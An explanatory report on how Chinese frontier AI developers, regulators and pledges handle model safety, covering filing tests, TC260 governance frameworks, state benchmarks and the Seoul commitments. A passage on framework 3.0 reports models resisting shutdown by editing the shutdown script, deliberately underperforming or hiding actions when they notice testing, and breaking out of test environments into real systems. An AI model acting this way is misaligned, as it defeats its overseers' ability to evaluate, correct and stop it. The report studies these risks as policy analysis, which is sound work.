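# Safety practices at Chinese frontier AI developers

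## Who the Chinese frontier developers are and what counts as a safety practice

An AI developer's safety practices are what it does to find out whether a model could cause serious harm and to prevent that harm. They include promises, tests, protective measures and decisions about who gets access to the model. China has nine main frontier developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose models are at or near the highest capability available, though some are closer to it than others. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large technology companies for which AI is one business among several. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun are start-ups that exist to build models.

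SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, used this list of nine when it reviewed 857 of their model releases. China Economic Review (2026) summarises the findings in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. Other lists would be defensible. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. Findings about the nine therefore may not apply to every strong Chinese model.

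### The nine developers

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A developer that releases open weights publishes those numbers for download, so anyone can run or modify the model. If the weights stay closed, users can reach the model only through the developer's own app or programming interface (API).

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Its flagship, Qwen4-Max, became generally available on 16 November 2026 after a five-day limited preview, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba kept the weights closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents this as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but the programmer Simon Willison, who keeps dated notes on Chinese releases, recorded that Alibaba had already withheld Qwen 3.7 Max in May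 2026 and then reversed itself in July with Qwen 3.8 Max.

In late August 2026, Tencent, the owner of WeChat, published the weights of Hy4 Preview, a text model with 770 billion parameters. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers the Doubao family of general-purpose models, mainly through its own apps and cloud service. Its best-known model abroad is the video generator Seedance. ByteDance paused Seedance's worldwide launch in 2026 after film studios threatened to sue. Baidu, the search company, makes the ERNIE models. It published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025 but not those of ERNIE 5.0, which it unveiled that November.

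The start-ups include DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. It released V4 Pro 0813, with 1.7 trillion parameters and open weights, in August 2026, and by late October it had V4.1-Flash-1017, a newer model in its lighter Flash line. Another start-up, Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin and others founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text.

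Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. As of the end of September 2026, its latest GLM model was GLM-5.3, which also has open weights. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that Yan Junjie co-founded in 2021, had released M3, a 428-billion-parameter model, by July 2026. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, founded StepFun, which is also in Shanghai and published the weights of its Step 3 model in July 2025.

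The start-ups tend to release open weights, while the large companies are mixed. But a company's choice can change with each release, as Alibaba's three decisions in 2026 show, so it is more reliable to classify individual models as open or closed than whole companies.

### The capability gap

How far these models trail the best Western ones depends on the measure used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It defines an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open weights came out. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The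 best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it has reached 93 because it grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. Counting from 23 October, when customers could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro through the API, the lag was about 52 days. On the other hand, Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. His comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max, so it measures the lag of open-weight models, the best of which happens to be Chinese, rather than the lag of Chinese models as a whole.

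The gap is larger in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on a cyber version of the group's capability index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October 2026, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

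Benchmarks may also understate the gap between the trailing models and the leading ones. When Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own office work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled fairly well. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says the lag could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Still, all of these estimates are under a year.

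A lag of months matters outside China because Western developers can use the time to help defenders prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview so capable at building cyberattacks that it gave access only to selected defenders, to let them repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Such a restriction protects people only until someone else releases a comparable model without one. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) were arguing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had done this with GLM-5.3, whose safeguards they considered weak. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and they grant that the same abilities help defenders too. But the argument does not depend on their view of GLM-5.3. If an openly downloadable model follows a restricted one by half a year, the protection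 then depends on whatever precautions the second developer took.

The models are also used outside China. Few people own a computer that can run Kimi K3, whose files take up 1.56 terabytes, but on the day Moonshot published them, seven hosting companies were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter. Choices made in Beijing can therefore affect a hospital in Europe that never deals with a Chinese company, either because the hospital uses such a model or because someone attacks it with one.

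### The parts of a safety practice

Suppose a company called Heron signs a *pledge*, a public promise about how it will handle risk. Heron promises to test its models for severe dangers before releasing them. The pledge leaves most of the details open, including which dangers Heron will test for and how much danger is too much.

A *safety framework* is a published policy in which a company states which risks it measures, what level of risk is intolerable, and what it does when a model nears that level. Heron's framework covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Heron will not release a model without extra protection if it can break into more than 5 of 20 simulated company networks without human help, and will not release it at all if it can break into more than 15.

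Heron then trains a model, Heron 3, and runs a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. Heron 3 breaks into 8 networks, a result that calls for action only because Heron set its thresholds beforehand. The company therefore adds *safeguards*, which are training, filters and access limits meant to stop harmful use. It trains the model to refuse requests for attacks and puts a filter on its API. Heron's staff then repeat the test on the protected model, using prompts meant to overcome its refusals, and they get into 2 networks.

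Heron's managers then make the *release decision*, which covers whether to release the model, to whom and in what form. They choose to sell access through the API and keep the weights closed, since anyone who downloads a model can remove much of its protection. They issue the model with a *system card*, the document that reports how a developer tested a model and what it found. Heron's card gives both results, the 8 and the 2, and describes how hard the staff tried.

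Finally, *outside testing* is done by people independent of the developer, some of them in government. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and the British government's institute AISI has run cyber tests on models from Zhipu and DeepSeek. Suppose an outside team spends a month testing Heron 3 with its safeguards on and gets into 11 networks. That would mean Heron's safeguards were much weaker than its own staff believed, and that its managers relied on a mistaken figure when they released the model.

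The example is simpler than any real company, but it shows why one part cannot replace another. Without a framework, Heron's managers could look at the result of 8, decide it was acceptable and move the threshold afterwards. Without a published system card, the outside team would have found a weakness but could not tell whether Heron had missed it or already knew about it. A company may also have a good filter but no framework, or a good framework that nobody applies, so evidence for one part is little evidence for the others.

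### The two meanings of anquan

Chinese documents use the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). A translator has to pick one English word or write both, and each choice may suggest something that the Chinese doesn't.

The December 2024 industry pledge, for example, has only *anquan* in its Chinese title, where the English version has "AI safety and security". Some Western readers took the pledge as evidence that Chinese developers worry about the same catastrophic risks as their American counterparts. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, compared it with a standard that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. The standard lists 31 main *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

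A developer's true announcement that its model has passed *anquan* testing can mislead readers even when a newspaper correctly translates the phrase as "safety testing". A reader who knows the American debate will think of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the developer may have checked only whether the model gives approved answers about Taiwan.

Colville goes further and suggests that the standard probably shows what the pledge means by *anquan*, since 10 of the pledge's 17 signatories contributed to the standard. That inference seems too quick, because a company can help write rules on political content and still mean something else by the word when it signs a promise about testing advanced models. His comparison does show that the word alone doesn't establish which risks a document covers, so one has to check the risks each document lists.

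### Unpublished and undone

The lack of a published evaluation does not prove that a company did not evaluate its model. SemiAnalysis found no published safety information for most of the releases it reviewed, but it added that the companies could have tested in private. Some unpublished testing almost certainly exists, because a company must file a model with the regulator and meet its standards before offering the model to the Chinese public. This does not imply that the company also tested whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks.

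How much a developer's silence reveals about its safety practices depends on the kind of practice. Pledges are public by nature, so a company that has published none has made none. The same goes for a safety framework as defined above, although a company may well have internal rules that do a similar job. Silence reveals very little about whether a company has run dangerous-capability evaluations, because the results can stay private for years without leaving any trace in the model. Outsiders can test a released model's safeguards, whatever its developer has published. If the model helps with an attack as soon as someone asks, its protection against that request is missing or does not work.

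## What Chinese rules and state testing require

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require one kind of safety testing from every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with other agencies in July 2023. *AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2025) likens the procedure to licensing because officials have to approve each system.

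The measures are general, and the details of the test are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The 31 risks that Colville compared with the industry pledge come from this standard. Its final text is dated 25 April 2025 and took effect that November. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft it. The "GB/T" in its number means that it is recommended, not compulsory, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing with the regulator, so a company that wants approval has little reason to ignore it.

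### From training data to approval

Before collecting training data, a developer must randomly sample each source, such as a website or a purchased collection, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". That term mainly covers content with any of 29 of the 31 risks. After collecting the data, the developer must sample each source again under the same 5% rule, then filter all the data with keywords, classification software or human checkers.

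For testing, the developer next needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and three banks of questions, which it updates every month. One bank holds at least 2,000 questions that might draw out bad answers. Another holds at least 500 questions the model should refuse. The third holds at least 500 questions the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" as well as gender, occupation and health.

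The developer then runs these tests:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
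| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Model refuses at most 5% |

The last row catches a model that avoids trouble by refusing everything to do with politics.

The rules also set conditions for the service around the model. The company must give users a way to complain and a convenient way (four clicks at most, for example) to stop it from training on what they type. It must have staff who monitor the service, and it must announce rules for acting against users who keep entering prohibited content, for instance by suspending them.

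The developer then files the model with the cyberspace authorities. According to Concordia AI, the authorities get access to the model before deployment to verify its performance, and both the provincial and national offices must approve. The developer must repeat the safety assessment in-house after every important update.

By the end of 2024, 302 systems had completed the process, 238 of them that year. The total is now higher because companies have kept filing.

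### The 31 risks and the pass marks

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", ranging from calls to overthrow the socialist system to pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and five are commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets. Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical information and finance. The list does not include helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or a model escaping human control.

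The technical document from which the national standard derives did mention such dangers. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, published it in February 2024. It referred to "long-term risks", and Concordia AI lists deceptive AI, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks among these. Neither the standard's requirements nor its list of risks contains a similar passage.

The pass marks also apply to the total, not to each risk. If a developer's bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model can give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass, so it could fail every question on terrorism and on two other risks with equally few questions, provided that it did well elsewhere. The refusal test is stricter, but with the minimum of 20 questions per risk in a bank of 500, a model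 could still pass it while failing every question on one risk.

This is a weakness in the arithmetic, and filing may work differently in practice. Officials try the model themselves and don't have to be as lenient. But the developer writes its own question bank, so it decides how hard the questions are. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that translated the standard in May 2026, considers it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

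### Weights released abroad and models used internally

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The Standardization Administration of China defines a provider as an organisation or individual that offers generative AI through an interactive or programmable interface, which in practice means an app, a website or an API.

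A developer that only posts weights on a foreign download site therefore does not have to file the model under the measures before posting them. If it also runs a Chinese chatbot on the same model, it has to file the chatbot. Someone else in China who downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them also becomes a provider and has the same duties. A hosting company in Europe that sells access only to Europeans does not become a provider.

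Models that a company uses only internally fall outside the measures for the same reason. A developer could train a model and use it in its own research for six months without ever showing it to the CAC. This exemption makes sense for a rule about what the public reads, but less sense for addressing loss of control, which could begin inside the company, or theft of the weights, which could happen without a public launch.

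### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The filing test remained focused on content, but official advice on AI risk moved closer to the dangers that Western safety frameworks cover. TC260 gives this advice in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. Unlike the company policies also called safety frameworks, it is a government document for the whole AI sector.

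TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024, covered the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, as well as loss of control over AI. It called for research on explaining how AI systems work and for a way to track safety incidents and share information about them.

TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the first version, but *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European standards office in China, reports that the new version classifies risks more finely and adds a scheme for grading them. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely.

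Sheehan and Singer (2025) give the most detailed English account of version 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Its drafters warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, and that a flaw in a base model could spread to everything built on it. The drafters' only remedy was to assess more carefully how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

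The drafters were more specific about weapons. They warned that terrorists might obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and proposed that developers keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. To prevent loss of control, they wanted humans to retain the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Both proposals are about prevention, and finding out how dangerous a model has become would still require testing it.

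TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) covered the event in English. The largest change is the attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. The framework now has separate risk categories for agents and robots, and an appendix on managing agents.

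Version 3.0 keeps version 2.0's governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Under this principle, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. According to the preface, AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own development through self-improvement, and attention and vigilance are needed over whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

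Among the risks inherent in models, the document lists that a model may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, actively deceive evaluators, hide its real capabilities or refuse instructions. A separate box cites industry reports of models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. In other reports, models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In others, models exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems to raise their scores.

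The drafters acknowledge that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, challenges the validity of safety evaluations. The state's own tests have the same problem, because a model that can recognise a question bank could give approved answers to all 1,000 questions and behave differently with customers. The national standard requires continuous monitoring after launch, which might catch bad answers to ordinary users, but it contains no test for whether a model was hiding a capability.

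#### Innovation as the first priority

In the opening principles, TC260 makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI safety governance. In the same sentence, it gives development and safety equal weight and makes preventing safety risks both the starting point and the goal. These three statements do not establish a clear order of precedence, and an official could cite any of them in a dispute.

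The more detailed principles are a better guide. Under them, regulators should tolerate research and new applications and use "sandboxes", supervised settings in which companies may make mistakes without the usual penalties. Regulators should also act promptly on risks to the public's rights, national security and human survival, but the principles do not specify how to recognise those risks in time. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice.

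#### Legal force

None of the three versions is binding. In a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 as guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick when they supervise a company. He expects companies that follow it to gain customers' trust. The interviewer mentioned that version 3.0 draws red lines for downloading and using open models. Because the document is guidance, crossing those lines carries no penalty of its own.

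Guidance can become rules, however, and in China this may happen quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, including standards on loss of control and on the use of AI for cyberattacks. Within the following nine months, standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes the yearly updates partly to the CAC's interest in keeping its influence over AI policy. But a standard on labels is much easier to write than one on loss of control, so the quick completion of the labelling standards is weak evidence of when a standard on loss of control will arrive.

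### The state-led benchmarks

Chinese state bodies also test models outside the filing process. The longest-running programme is that of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT works with the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), the body behind the December 2024 industry pledge, which helps it persuade companies to take part.

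The first AI Safety Benchmark, from April 2024, covered ethics, data security and content security. Most of it dealt with familiar content problems, but it also included questions about hazardous chemicals and about a model's desire for power or hostility to humanity. A model's answers about its own inclinations are weaker evidence than its behavior when it has a chance to gain power.

A year later the programme seemed to have shrunk. The results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, noted this in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In the hallucination test he found in a later CAICT report, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

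Ding later corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), saying he had overlooked a set of tests on models that write code. CAICT published the results of those tests in July 2025. It tested 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

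CAICT named the companies in this test but mostly concealed which result belonged to which model. Customers could not tell which two models were high-risk, and outside researchers could not check the ratings. The same report describes an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1, which it tested with the financial technology company Ant Group. They found sensitive content in 6% of R1's reasoning processes, the text the model produces while working towards an answer.

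The 2026 round is broader still. CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and public results. The round's five categories cover the safety of models themselves, development platforms, applications, infrastructure, and the use of AI for security work. The individual tests include one for coding models, one for smartphones with AI, and one for automating the safety testing of agents. Since 2024, the focus has shifted from a model's attitudes to the security of software and products. The coding test is more relevant to cyberattacks than a hallucination score is, but the smartphone test does not assess risks from biological weapons.

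The ministry began a second benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which works under the ministry, was recruiting companies and experts to help build the benchmark because the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate. The plan covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will automatically feed models many varied inputs, stress-test them and try to get round their safeguards, under human oversight.

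The new benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard, which the centre helped to draft. If these are the same 31 risks, the benchmark will improve testing for prohibited content, data leaks and discrimination but add no tests of dangerous capabilities. As of July the centre was still looking for partners, so there were no results or companies to name.

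### Compliance without a dangerous-capability evaluation

SemiAnalysis claimed in October 2026 that a company can meet every Chinese rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. The claim is correct for the rules on public chatbots.

Some of the 31 risks are broad, such as the promotion of terrorism, endangering national security and any other content that the law prohibits. A careful developer could include questions about explosives or malware under these headings, and an official could insist on it. But the test would still measure only whether the model gives an unacceptable answer, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model can do for someone who gets past its refusals, or removes them after downloading the weights.

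The developer of Heron 3, the invented model that broke into 8 of 20 simulated company networks, could comply fully with China's filing rules without learning that the model can break into anything. To file it, staff would ask the model 300 questions that it should refuse, and it would pass this part of the test if it refused at least 285. They would not have to build a simulated network.

Some Chinese experts describe the gap in similar terms. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a professor at the same university as Wen Yuheng, said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She said it relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report on version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology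 centre said that routine professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing. Another official in the report described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. That system could eventually support tests of dangerous capabilities if such tests were required.

"Every rule" is still a strong phrase, because the CAC has access to a model before approving it and could ask for a cyber test in an individual case without telling the public.

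#### The triggers in EU and California law

European and Californian law tie safety duties to a model's capability. Both estimate capability from the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can calculate that amount before anyone tests the model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also classify a model this way based on its capabilities. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess whether a model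 could contribute to a catastrophe. The framework must also cover risks from models they use only internally.

These laws also have weaknesses. A well-trained model below the line can be more dangerous than a poor one above it. California also largely lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so a company could comply by adopting a framework that is easy to satisfy. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on how the state carries it out, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond California. Still, a developer that ignored dangerous capabilities altogether would break either law once its model crossed the line, but could obtain approval in China.

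The European rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. A Chinese developer may therefore have to carry out an evaluation for the EU that Chinese rules do not require.

### The planned AI law

China has announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI but has not enacted one. In May 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law as "under preparation" for submission to the legislature. Two months later, an official of the legislature signalled a slower approach, in which the state would mostly apply existing rules flexibly and pass minor legislation where necessary. In January 2025 the Communist Party's annual conference on legal affairs called for legislation to fill gaps in areas including AI. At that point, Concordia AI considered it uncertain when or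 whether a first draft would appear.

The words "full life cycle" matter for frontier models because the 2023 measures apply only once a company offers a service to the public. A law that also covered development could apply to models in training or internal use, and to weights a company prepares for release abroad. It would also have to specify which capabilities developers must test for, and what they must do when they find them, to close the gap SemiAnalysis describes.

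## The Seoul commitments and the Chinese industry pledge

China has no law that requires developers to look for dangerous capabilities, so any promise to do so is voluntary. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) published the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that December. Of the nine developers, Zhipu and MiniMax signed both, while Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent signed only the Chinese pledge. At the start of 2026, Moonshot and StepFun had signed neither.

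### The promises made in Seoul

The full text of the Seoul commitments is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, how people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

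The company must also set thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. It has to explain how it chose them, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close each model is to a threshold. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one, so a general promise to avoid unacceptable harm would not be enough. The company then sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot reduce the risk.

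They agreed to publish a safety framework showing how they had done all this. It was due before the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

Each company chooses the threshold at which it promises to halt, so how strict the promise is depends on the company. Heron, the invented developer, would not release a model that could break into more than 15 of 20 simulated networks. It could have set the limit at 19 and still met the commitment. The signatories agreed to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds they choose.

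The commitments also apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition would let a company whose best model is three months behind claim that it has no frontier model. That would be an odd defence for a company that volunteered to sign, since it would mean the commitments had covered none of its models.

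Signatories may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share this information with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. A Chinese signatory could therefore give its detailed test results only to the Chinese government without breaking the commitments, but it would still have to publish a framework.

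#### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so other Chinese companies had at least some chance to take part.

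The UK government's press release for the announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes a statement by Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng. He said that artificial general intelligence could transform many parts of life and brought a "crucial responsibility" to ensure safety. He called for robust safety measures to align AI with human values and ethical standards, but did not mention thresholds or the framework his company had just promised to publish. In the same release, Zeng Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted companies to make their thresholds interoperable and to share their experience of assessing risks, so that they would not repeat one another's mistakes.

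According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations joined the list on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them from the updated document as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, is not one of the nine developers.

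MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the Paris summit, the deadline for publishing a framework, so they either had one nearly ready or signed knowing that they would be late. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework. None of the 12 were Chinese, and five signatories from other countries, including Mistral and Samsung, were also missing.

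### The Chinese pledge

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the AIIA commitments on 24 December 2024. The English text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), contains six promises:

1. **Risk management.** Appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialist teams. Define "realistic" risk baselines, take appropriate safety measures when releasing open-source systems, and manage risks from development through to deployment.
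2. **Testing.** Have red-teaming specialists test each model before its release or update. For large models, give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. **Data.** Detect data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data. Encrypt operational data, restrict access to it and prevent models from leaking it.
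4. **Infrastructure.** Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, attack them regularly in simulated break-ins and prepare a response to incidents.
5. **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures and describe each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. Inform the public of potential risks, for instance in model documentation or service agreements.
6. **Research.** Study the risks of new applications such as agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and share the findings with the public.

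Seven of the nine developers signed. The English list gives legal names, so ByteDance appears as its subsidiary Beijing Volcano Engine, MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu and DeepSeek as "DeepQuest". The other ten signatories were 01.AI, 360 Security, Ant Group, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.

Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. The total was still 22 in January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from the state institute that drafted the pledge. Moonshot and StepFun had therefore still not joined.

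Moonshot's absence is notable because the company had the best open-weight model in the world on 3 December 2026, by Raschka's comparison. A missing signature leaves outsiders without a promise to hold a company to, but it does not show that the company tests less than its competitors. StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo did sign an international statement in July 2025 that called for safety assurances from frontier developers and verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, but his signature does not commit the company to anything. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists him beside scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

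### How the two texts differ

Both groups of companies promised to red-team their models. Singer writes that both also promised to look for severe threats. That is accurate for Seoul, where companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". The Chinese testing clause mentions neither severe threats nor outside testers. A company could satisfy it by having its own staff check whether a model gives sound medical and legal advice. The clause does, however, explicitly require companies to test before every update as well as every release.

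The Chinese pledge's closest equivalent to a threshold is the "risk baseline". The Chinese wording roughly means a baseline that fits actual needs (reprinted with a later version of the pledge on the news site Secrss, 2025). Signatories do not have to publish the baseline, explain it or tie it to a severe danger. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also found that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis than the pledge on defining critical thresholds.

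Only the Seoul signatories promised to hold back a model that remains too dangerous. Suppose a company that had signed only the Chinese pledge found that its model could break into 18 of 20 networks. The company would have to follow its procedures for reducing risk and mention the danger in its documentation. It could then release the weights if it took the safety measures it considered appropriate. The pledge does not specify what the company must do if those measures fail, although a baseline arguably has no purpose unless the company acts when a model crosses it.

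Singer suggests that such limits may have been left out because the Chinese government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, did not want to appear to overregulate them. This explanation is plausible. CAICT's own account of Seoul, in its January 2026 report, also leaves out the limits. It says the signatories promised to complete specified tests before release but does not mention thresholds or halting.

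**Transparency.** Both pledges call for disclosing a model's capabilities and limitations. The Seoul signatories also promised to report publicly on how they carry out their commitments and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. The Chinese signatories promised to disclose their safety measures, but a short description in a service agreement might satisfy that promise.

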